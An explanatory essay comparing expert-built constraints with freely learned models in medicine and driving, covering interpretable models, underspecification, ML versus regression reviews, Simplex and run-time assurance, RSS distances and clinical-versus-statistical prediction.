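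Sometimes there are no outcomes to fit a model to. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the city could not delay the choice until it had seen how many people each type injured. Researchers asked policymakers what mattered to them, and ballistics experts then rated the bullets for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city adopted it. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

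### Rudin's argument for models that experts can inspect

If many sets of weights predict about equally well, a designer can choose among them on other grounds. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, extends this idea to models of every kind. Rudin calls the models that come close to the best achievable accuracy the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough for an expert to inspect, and choosing that model sacrifices little or no accuracy. She makes this claim mainly for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns.

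Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest from more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS searched for short lists of rules and found one with three. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, this list and COMPAS had similar error rates. Staff are also less likely to make a mistake when using the short list. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

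This comparison supports small models but not expert-made ones. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS, while an algorithm derived the three rules from past cases. In her account, experts should instead prepare meaningful variables, decide what makes a model understandable in their field, and look for faults in the result. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by using an interpretable model to find and correct errors in the data.

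Rudin presents the Rashomon argument as a likely explanation, not a theorem. A large set of good models may not contain a simple one, and she accepts that finding one if it exists can be very hard computationally. The set also tends to shrink as data accumulate, because more cases reveal differences between models that once seemed equally good. Her argument, like the break-even calculation, is therefore most persuasive when data are scarce.

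She suggests that governments could ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. A milder proposal would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. This seems easier to defend, since it would be useful even in fields where the Rashomon argument turns out to be false.

### Additive models and monotonic constraints

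An additive model is one of the forms that Rudin recommends. For a risk p and variables x₁ to xₖ, it can be written as

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that the model learns for one variable. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line, and in HEART each item has three levels. A cardiologist can look at the curve for age on its own and ask why it dips at 70. Designers can also add a term for a pair of variables that experts expect to interact, such as age and the ECG.

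A monotonic constraint fixes only a direction. If t is a patient's troponin level and z stands for everything else in the record, the constraint is

f(t, z) ≤ f(t′, z) whenever t ≤ t′

If two patients are otherwise identical, the model can never assign a lower risk to the one with more troponin. This is a hard constraint, but the model still learns the size and shape of the effect from the data. Designers can impose the constraint on complicated models as well as simple ones.

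Suppose a hospital has 100 patients in each of three troponin bands, and 2, 6 and 5 patients have an event, from the lowest band to the highest. An unconstrained model would predict lower risk in the highest band than in the middle one. If the model is constrained so that risk cannot fall as troponin rises, it averages the two bands and gives risks of 2%, 5.5% and 5.5%. Once each band holds thousands of patients and the observed rates rise in the expected order, the constraint has no effect on the estimates. The same kind of constraint would have stopped a well-known pneumonia model from treating asthma as a sign of low risk.

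The expert has to be right about the direction of the effect, though. Both very low and very high potassium are dangerous, so a model that could only raise the risk as potassium rises would be wrong about patients with very low potassium, however much data it had. An expert who knows this can replace the potassium level with its distance from the normal range and safely require the risk to rise with that distance.

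### Models that tie in testing and diverge in use

More data will not settle every question if all the data are of the same kind, although the break-even calculation suggests that it eventually will. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on a standard test. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers at the start of training, then determine which model it produces, and the models can behave very differently on other kinds of cases.

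Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person is infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from this period are therefore enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. The three pairs of values below all produce growth of 0.2 a day but very different peaks.

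| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 48% |

A virologist who knows that patients are infectious for about five days can choose between these rows at once, whereas counting early cases more precisely would not help. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists who advise governments use such outside knowledge, along with data on how often people meet.

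The same thing happened with medical models. The team trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. Two had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. Another test used fifteen versions of a model that predicts kidney injury from the records of 703,782 American veterans. They scored almost the same on ordinary test data, but their performance fell by different amounts when the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Two versions that differed only in their random numbers mostly changed their decisions at different points in patients' records.

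Doctors know that the hour of a blood test reflects ward routine more than the state of a patient's kidneys. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers removed the time information, and the model did just as well on the ordinary test. If several models perform equally well and at least one of them is plausible, a constraint that rules out the implausible ones need not reduce accuracy. This is perhaps the best reply to the worry that built-in knowledge limits a model's performance.

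Simple models can have this problem too. The same researchers built 1,000 linear scores that predict eye pressure from genes, choosing different representatives from groups of genetic variants that usually occur together. The scores performed about equally well on British people in the UK Biobank, a large research database. Their performance varied far more on people whom the study classed as non-British, and a score's rank in the first group was a poor guide to its rank in the second. An expert could have inspected every score, but would also have needed to know which variants actually affect eye pressure, which the weights would not have shown.

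Heart-risk models have a similar problem with individual patients. HealthExec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction* describes a comparison of 19 models that performed similarly across a population but often gave the same patient very different risks. This was true of conventional statistical models as well as machine learning. Models of both kinds also substantially underestimated risk if they ignored censoring, which occurs when patients leave a study before anyone can see whether they fall ill. To correct this, the modeller has to know how the records came about; better data on the same patients would not be enough.

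Someone who prefers free learning could accept all this and still reject constraints, because developers could train many models, test each on unfamiliar cameras and altered records, and keep the one that performs best. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such tests, but in their study success on one test was often a poor predictor of success on another. Developers would therefore still need expert knowledge to decide which changes matter, though they would use it to choose between finished models instead of shaping them. The study is six years old, and its models are small by current standards. But it found the same variation in an image model that Google had pretrained on 300 million pictures, so more data alone had not removed it by then.

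### Logistic regression against machine learning

Hospitals have plenty of tabular data for testing these arguments. Logistic regression usually starts from variables experts have picked and assumes that their effects add up on the log-odds scale. Machine-learning methods such as random forests and neural networks can drop that assumption. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) found no average difference in AUC between logistic regression and machine learning across 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. As Hu and colleagues point out, 56 of the 71 studies in that review did not report calibration, so it mostly compared how well the methods ranked patients by risk.

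Reviews since then have mostly found small or uncertain differences. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) reports average AUCs of 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.76 for machine learning. In *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes*, Zhang, Daniel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found no significant difference for premature birth or for babies who are small for their age. Machine learning did better for stillbirth (p = 0.03). One such result among three tests is weak evidence, and almost all the studies had a high risk of bias. But stillbirth is rare, and we would expect machine learning to do worse when events are scarce.

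A lack of statistical significance doesn't prove that two methods are equally good. *Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods* (Nayebirad et al., 2025) reviewed studies of patients who had a procedure to open a coronary artery. For predicting short-term death, machine learning had an AUC of 0.91 and logistic regression had 0.85. For major cardiac events, the AUCs were 0.85 and 0.75. Neither difference was statistically significant, but either would matter to a hospital if it were real. Most of the studies also had a high risk of bias.

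*Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026) covers a complication of stomach-cancer surgery. It is more careful in one respect, because it compares models on patients from outside the original study. Machine learning again did better, at 0.846 against 0.775, but only two of the six models used it.

Flexible models can also be unreliable when data are scarce, even if their average performance looks good. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will not recover even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), while machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The review attributes the weak results to small samples and overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns.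 Overfitting may also explain some of the excellent results, since most of the models had little testing on outside patients.

Tabular foundation models, the newest general models for tables, are a harder test for the constrained approach. Developers train them on millions of simulated tables. Given a hospital's records, such a model can then estimate risks for new patients without further fitting. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers better on average than logistic regression on each of 14 loan datasets. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that the ties in medicine may not last.

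In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients with known true risks and compared three foundation models with a form of logistic regression designed for small samples. On one main measure of calibration, whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious, each foundation model matched the regression in 36 or 37 of 48 scenarios. Each did better in four, all with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. A prior should help most when data are this scarce, and training on simulated tables appears to have supplied one, though that prior contains no medical knowledge.

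With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 3%, there were only about 90 events, and the regression and the two better foundation models produced risks close to the truth in only 35% to 50% of samples. At event rates of 10% and 30%, they did so in 63% to 83% of samples. Changing the type of model did little to make up for having few events. With 200 patients, an additive model with a free curve for each variable was the least accurate, so a model that people can inspect can still be too flexible for a small dataset.

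The third foundation model, TabICLv2, shows the effect of a badly chosen constraint. Its developers chose a fixed setting that makes predictions more extreme. At a true event rate of 3%, the model's results got worse as the sample grew from 1,000 to 3,000 patients, and its average prediction at 3,000 was below 2.4%. In simulations with a 10% event rate, turning the setting off removed about half of the model's error at 3,000 patients.

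Ebrahim also drew 1,000 random scenarios. The foundation models had clearly lower calibration error than the regression in 25% to 38% of them and clearly higher error in none. A good foundation model is therefore a reasonable choice for a hospital that has only tabular data and no expert knowledge to add. When the event rate differed between populations, every model needed correcting. Refitting the intercept and slope on 500 local patients largely corrected the error, but in simulations, refitting on only 100 often made calibration worse.

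None of these comparisons removes expert knowledge entirely. In the clinical studies, both kinds of model usually received variables that doctors had chosen to measure and record. Hu and colleagues describe typical clinical tables as having a few meaningful variables, mostly simple effects and a lot of noise. Dawes found that weights matter little under these conditions. A tie between logistic regression and a neural network on such a table suggests that the additive form loses little accuracy, but it doesn't show how either model would perform if nobody had chosen the variables.

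### Images, text and sensor data

The case for built-in knowledge is weaker when experts cannot name the variables. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers. No dermatologist can say whether a brighter pixel near the centre should raise the estimated risk of skin cancer, because the answer changes when the camera moves. In the break-even calculation, b is so large for any single pixel that the expert's figure is worth almost no cases. Hu and colleagues accept that machine learning is clearly better for medical images and text, and Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Weather is a partial exception among sensor data, because physical equations apply directly to measured winds and temperatures.

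Rudin's alternative for images is to constrain how a network reaches its answer. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the unconstrained ones the researchers built them from. The researchers chose how the network would reason, but it still had to learn which heads and throats to look for, so they put in much less knowledge than cardiologists put into HEART.

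A record of chest pain contains both kinds of data. Troponin is a single number with a known direction, while the patient's account is text and the ECG is a trace from a sensor. A designer could constrain only the part that experts understand:

log(p / (1 − p)) = g(account, ECG) + f(troponin), where f never decreases

Here g can be a large network with no constraints on what it learns. If two patients had the same account and ECG, the model would always assign a higher risk to the one with higher troponin. This guarantee fails if a doctor's note in the text mentions the troponin result, because g could then learn to lower the risk by more than f raises it.

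## The case for a free model whose actions are checked

A constraint inside a model can fail when the model can get the same information from another input, as when a doctor's note lets a network offset the troponin term. A hospital can avoid this by applying the rule to the model's output instead. The network uses the notes, the ECG and the blood tests without restriction to estimate a risk. A separate program then keeps every patient with raised troponin in hospital, whatever the estimate. Supporters of this arrangement would leave the model's inferences unrestricted and use expert knowledge to limit how the system acts on them.

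Supporters of this approach accept much of the case for free learning. A driving model whose actions are checked can still use a pedestrian's posture, because it plans directly from camera images rather than from a hand-written record of the scene. But data on disasters are scarce, so supporters don't want safety to depend on what the model has learned about them.

### How the Simplex architecture works

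Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the pattern in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting a list. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter any. A small program then reads through the result once to check that it is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

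Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is the correct one. Sha's solution, the Simplex architecture, is to ask whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. It needs a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. The cycle runs as follows:

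1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. It works out whether the simple controller could keep the machine safe from that state onwards.
4. If so, the command goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the machine is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

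The third step has to look ahead, because breaking a rule can become unavoidable before it happens. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but which no controller can stop in time. A car with speed v and braking b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which is 50 metres at 20 m/s with braking of 4 m/s². The decision module must therefore step in when the car is 50 metres from the wall, two and a half seconds before it would hit the wall at its current speed.

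Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the old one could fly it stably. The same arrangement suits learned controllers. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, lists neural networks among the technologies for the high-performance part.

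### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Run-time assurance systems replace or modify unsafe commands while a machine is operating. They can also guard against human failure. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

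Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path of this one recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path comes within a safety margin of the terrain. It doesn't need a model of the pilot's intentions. Hobbs and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, such a check gets no harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to verify it again when the controller changes. This is a considerable advantage when the controller is a learned model that its developers retrain every few months.

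A Simplex system switches abruptly from one controller to the other. A safety filter is a gentler variant that applies the safe command closest to the proposed one. If a driving model outputs a command to accelerate at 1 m/s², but the car must brake at 0.5 m/s² or more to stay safe, the filter brakes at 0.5, whereas a Simplex system might brake at 4. Hobbs and colleagues say filters avoid the jerky switching of Simplex systems. But Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, say filters introduce rapid switching of their own. Their Simplex design for mobile robots selects from several backup controllers, and it stayed safe when they introduced faults and when the main controller was trained only by imitation.

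The backup can even be a learned model, as long as the monitor checks each escape path before using it. If the backup fails to find a new path, the machine follows the last one that passed the check. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that this design is safe under their assumptions. In their simulations, the design prevented collisions in groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

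### A worked check: the safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies the idea to road traffic. Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, developed it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into rules that engineers could prove a car obeys. One rule is not to hit another car from behind.

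The minimum following distance covers the worst case within stated limits. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The car behind keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes only as hard as it has promised to. The gap must be at least

d = max{0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)}

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| vᵣ | Speed of the car behind | 20 m/s |
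| v_f | Speed of the car in front | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
| a | Its greatest acceleration during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | The least it will brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | The most the car in front will brake | 8 m/s² |

In the example, the car behind covers 10 metres during its response time at its original speed, plus 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. It is then moving at 21 m/s and needs 21²/8, or 55.1 metres, to stop. The car in front stops in 20²/16, or 25 metres. The minimum gap is

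10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres

or about 40 metres, which the car behind covers in two seconds.

If the gap falls below the minimum, the model may choose any action for half a second, as long as the car does not accelerate at more than 2 m/s². The car must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the car in front works step by step through time. Whenever a safe gap becomes unsafe, the car has just enough room to complete this response, so it reaches a safe gap or a standstill without a crash, and the same argument applies from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed with a theorem-proving program that cars following these rules do not collide.

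RSS also avoids the conflicts that can arise between hand-written rules. Each nearby car sets an upper limit on how much the self-driving car may accelerate, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies all the others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a single badly chosen rule would destroy this property. If the car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at once. The guarantee covers only crashes that the self-driving car would cause, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop others from steering into it.

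### Waymo's validation layer and "compound AI"

Several companies now say they check the output of a learned driving model before the car acts on it. Their accounts give few details.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 post, describes a generative model that proposes trajectories for the car and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. The model's modules exchange learned signals, but the model also produces explicit objects, their attributes and a map of the road. Waymo says these outputs make validation possible. A check on following distance, for example, needs the position and speed of the car in front.

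Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, says that the layer compares every proposed trajectory with "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". The layer is a backstop against any path that would break a limit or risk a collision. In the same post, Waymo praises large models for letting data determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors". Waymo thus wants little hand-written knowledge inside its model but keeps some in the layer that checks the model's trajectories.

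This layer is more complex than the verified component in Sha's design. Waymo calls it AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. According to the December post, the foundation model that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If that model fails to detect a cyclist, the check could miss the cyclist too, even though Waymo describes the layer as independent. Waymo does not say in either post how much of the layer is learned or how often it rejects a plan. Waymo's safety record covers the whole system, so it does not isolate this layer's contribution.

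General Motors calls its approach "compound AI". Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, says that adding guardrails to a pure end-to-end model makes it safer but leaves its decisions hard to inspect and validate. GM therefore also has the model produce readable outputs, such as maps and the tracks of other vehicles, which both the planner and the guardrails use. Training can still adjust the whole system together. Mobileye's *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry?* (2026) uses the same term for something closer to a traditional modular system, with several independent kinds of sensor, so a carmaker that advertises compound AI could mean either design.

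### Thresholds set by stated costs

In medicine the decision often depends on a probability, and the rule placed around the model can be a threshold. Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, such as a needless referral, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, a missed emergency. Count correct decisions as costing nothing. Referring the patient then has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and not referring has an expected cost of pC_FN. Referral is better when

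(1 − p)C_FP < pC_FN

Adding pC_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p(C_FP + C_FN), so the doctor should act when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 6% risk of an emergency. Sending them all home would miss 60 emergencies, and referring them all would mean 940 needless referrals. If one miss is as bad as 10 needless referrals, the misses count as 600 referrals, so the patients should go home. At a ratio of 20 they count as 1,200, so the hospital should see them all, even though the model's estimate is the same. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) argues that no ratio is right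 everywhere, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably differ. A model given no ratio still behaves as if it had one, and in the paper's emergency triage experiment this implied ratio varied from model to model.

A threshold outside the model can also compensate for poor calibration. If a model's estimates are always half the true risk, a hospital that wants to act at a true risk of 1 in 11 can set the threshold at 1 in 22 and make the same decisions as it would with a well-calibrated model. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from a small sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. This works only while the model ranks patients well and its errors stay stable, so the hospital has to repeat the review periodically.

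A threshold gives weaker protection than a limit such as the RSS distance, because it relies on the model's own estimate. If the model gives a patient with a heart attack a risk of 0.1%, no sensible threshold will catch the mistake. A rule that keeps every patient with raised troponin in hospital would catch it if the blood test was positive. A hospital can use both, and keep a patient when either the estimated risk or the troponin level is too high.

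### When perception is wrong

Any check depends on accurate inputs. If a car's sensors report a gap of 45 metres when the true gap is 35, the RSS rule in the example will approve a dangerous distance. If perception misses the car in front altogether, the rule has nothing to apply to. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) makes the related point that Simplex protects against faults in the complex controller only if the decision module and the simple controller run correctly.

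An automatic safety system can cause a disaster when it acts on bad data. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a system called MCAS lowered the nose when the wing appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle. One activation could move the horizontal tail about 2.5 degrees in 9.3 seconds. Lala (2019) identifies the angle reading as a single point of failure. False readings triggered MCAS in two fatal crashes, although pilots had switches that could disconnect it.

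Engineers can have the system check its own data before it acts. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because faulty navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But this leaves pilots without the protection while the fault lasts.

Another solution is to use separate sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect every object. If each misses one object in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss an object once in a million. But if fog or glare makes both miss it in one case in 10,000, joint misses are about a hundred times as frequent. Independence therefore matters more than the number of sensors, which is why shared learned components in a validation layer are a concern.

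### When caution does harm

A designer can make RSS safer by assuming cars in front brake harder, but the required gaps soon become impractical. In the example, assuming unlimited braking would raise the minimum distance from 40 to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this assumption would prevent normal traffic flow, and want regulators to set reasonable values.

Road conditions matter even more. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated that a car on ice at 25 m/s might need to stay more than half a kilometre behind a car on a good surface. That gap would be impractical on a dry road. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, each with its own proven limits, so that a car on a dry, flat road can follow more closely than one near a freezing bridge. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified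 its conditions correctly.

Stopping is not always safe either. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some Waymo cars halted in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve round them, Fortune (2025) reported. Waymo attributed this to a cautious rule about remote help, which is separate from the validation layer. Its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and added to congestion, according to Waymo, quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*.

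It is sensible for one car to ask for help, but here the whole fleet met the same problem on the same evening. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency vehicles. Waymo responded with a software update to let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Designers therefore have to test what happens when every machine uses the same fallback at once.

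The designers of Auto GCAS tried from the start to avoid needless interventions. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off, so a version that intervened earlier might have saved fewer lives. In tests, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to recover.

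### Goals and errors that limits cannot handle

The sorting example makes the approach look better than it usually is, because a program can test everything that matters about a sorted list, and few decisions can be tested so completely. A pump can enforce a maximum dose of morphine, but no simple limit can establish whether a patient is comfortable. A car can obey every distance rule and still be unable to interpret a police officer's gestures. A check that rejects a bad proposal also cannot supply a good one, so a weak model behind a strong check will be safe but not very useful. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

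Medicine also lacks a reliable safe action to fall back on. A car can usually pull over, but admitting a patient needlessly does harm, and adding a HEART score condition to an already good troponin procedure would have caused many needless admissions. Supporters can reply that limits need to cover only a few intolerable outcomes, such as a lethal dose, and can leave everything else to the model. That seems right, but most of the quality of care would still depend on how well the model has learned.

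An error in a limit affects every case the limit covers. Koopman and colleagues found that the original RSS formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision that happens before they stop. Suppose the car behind can brake at 8 m/s² and the car in front at only 4 m/s², with the other values as before. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, because the car behind would stop sooner. But the car behind would close in by 1.9 metres before its stronger braking took effect, so at any smaller gap it would hit the car in front. The original proof assumed that the car behind brakes less strongly, so Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation for the missing case.

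People could find and repair this mistake because the formula was explicit, whereas a similar mistake in a large network might have gone unnoticed. But a proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the original 40-metre gap is five metres too short, and in the worst case the car behind hits it at about 6 m/s. In case a limit is wrong, Auto GCAS lets the pilot interrupt a recovery, choose a lower level of protection or turn the system off. That helps only if the pilot is better than the system at judging when the limit is wrong.

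## Do experts or formulas combine evidence better?

Letting a person overrule an automatic system makes sense only if the person judges better than the system. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for about a century, and Paul Meehl gave the comparison its standard form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical judgement, an expert combines the evidence mentally, while statistical prediction uses a fixed formula based on past outcomes. "Clinical" here covers parole boards and loan officers as well as doctors.

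### Meehl's question

Meehl's comparison has conditions that both sides of the debate often forget. As Recht explains, the question must have a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. The expert and the formula must have the same information, which can include the expert's impressions, such as how anxious a patient seems, if somebody records them in a form the formula can use. Whichever predicts more accurately over many cases wins. To keep the comparison fair to the experts, Dawes and colleagues stress that the formula must not owe its success to overfitting, so researchers should test it on new cases or fix its weights in advance.

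Meehl concluded that under these conditions statistical prediction would never do worse than clinical judgement. But he thought clinicians' expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

### Burgess and the Illinois parolees

In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each man paroled from Illinois prisons, including his age, his type of offence and whether he had held a job. He gave one point for each favourable fact and added up the points. The table below shows the results for 1,000 men, reprinted in Schuessler's history of parole prediction, with some rows merged.

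| Favourable factors | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 13 to 15 | 231 | 4.8% |
| 10 to 12 | 304 | 23% |
| 7 to 9 | 287 | 44% |
| 5 or 6 | 85 | 67% |
| 2 to 4 | 25 | 76% |

These figures imply an AUC of about 0.79. Prison psychiatrists had also judged whether the men were likely to violate parole. Recht compares two of the psychiatrists with a rule that predicts success for anyone with at least ten points.

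| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count | 86% | 51% |

Accounts of the study differ. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that, for 3,000 parolees, three psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They add that the psychiatrists left many cases undecided, while the count covered every man. If the undecided cases were the hard ones, the psychiatrists' percentages overstate their accuracy.

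The count also had an advantage, because the heading of Burgess's table refers to factors "above the average", which suggests that he used the same men's records to decide what was favourable. With 21 simple choices and so many men, this probably helped the count only a little. The count was not especially accurate as a yes-or-no rule. It predicted 722 of the 1,000 outcomes correctly, compared with 715 for predicting that everybody would succeed. It was useful because it separated men with a 1.5% risk of failure from men with a 76% risk.

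Later studies often gave the experts more information than the formula. In 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's school record. The counsellors had the same information plus more tests, an eight-page form and an interview. According to Grove and Meehl, the counsellors predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades significantly worse.

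Dawes and colleagues describe a parole study in Pennsylvania from the late 1970s. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with what happened in the following year, while a formula using type of offence, earlier convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22. The parole board almost always followed the interviewers, so the men the interviewers thought most dangerous probably stayed in prison and were left out of the comparison, which would make the ratings look worse than they were. But the formula was tested on the same released men, and even its success was very modest. Much of what decides whether someone reoffends, such as which old friends he runs into, happens after the prediction.

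### What the meta-analyses found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest synthesis of studies comparing experts with formulas. It covers 136 studies, with 617 comparisons, of predictions about health and human behaviour. The formulas ranged from a cutoff on one variable to early artificial intelligence. The researchers converted the results to a common scale and took the median difference between expert and formula for each study. They called a difference clear if it was at least as large as the difference between hit rates of 50% and 60%.

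By this standard, the formula was clearly better in about 46% of studies, the two were level in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in 6%. With other methods of analysis, the formula's share ranged from 33% to 47% and the clinician's from 6% to 16%. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. If experts and formulas were equally good, each should have had about half of the clear wins, but clinicians had only eight of 72 in the early count that Grove and Meehl published. Neither experience nor professional training made much difference.

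Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) compared clinicians only with statistical formulas, in counselling psychology and related fields. Recht reports that 52% of their 48 comparisons favoured the formula, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician. The two reviews cover some of the same literature, so they are not fully independent.

Despite these results, a formula will not always beat an expert. In the few direct comparisons of diagnostic rules with doctors' judgement, the rules have rarely been better overall. Often one missed fewer sick patients and the other cleared more healthy ones, largely because they used different thresholds for diagnosis. Which is preferable then depends on the harm ratio.

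### What clinicians knew when they won

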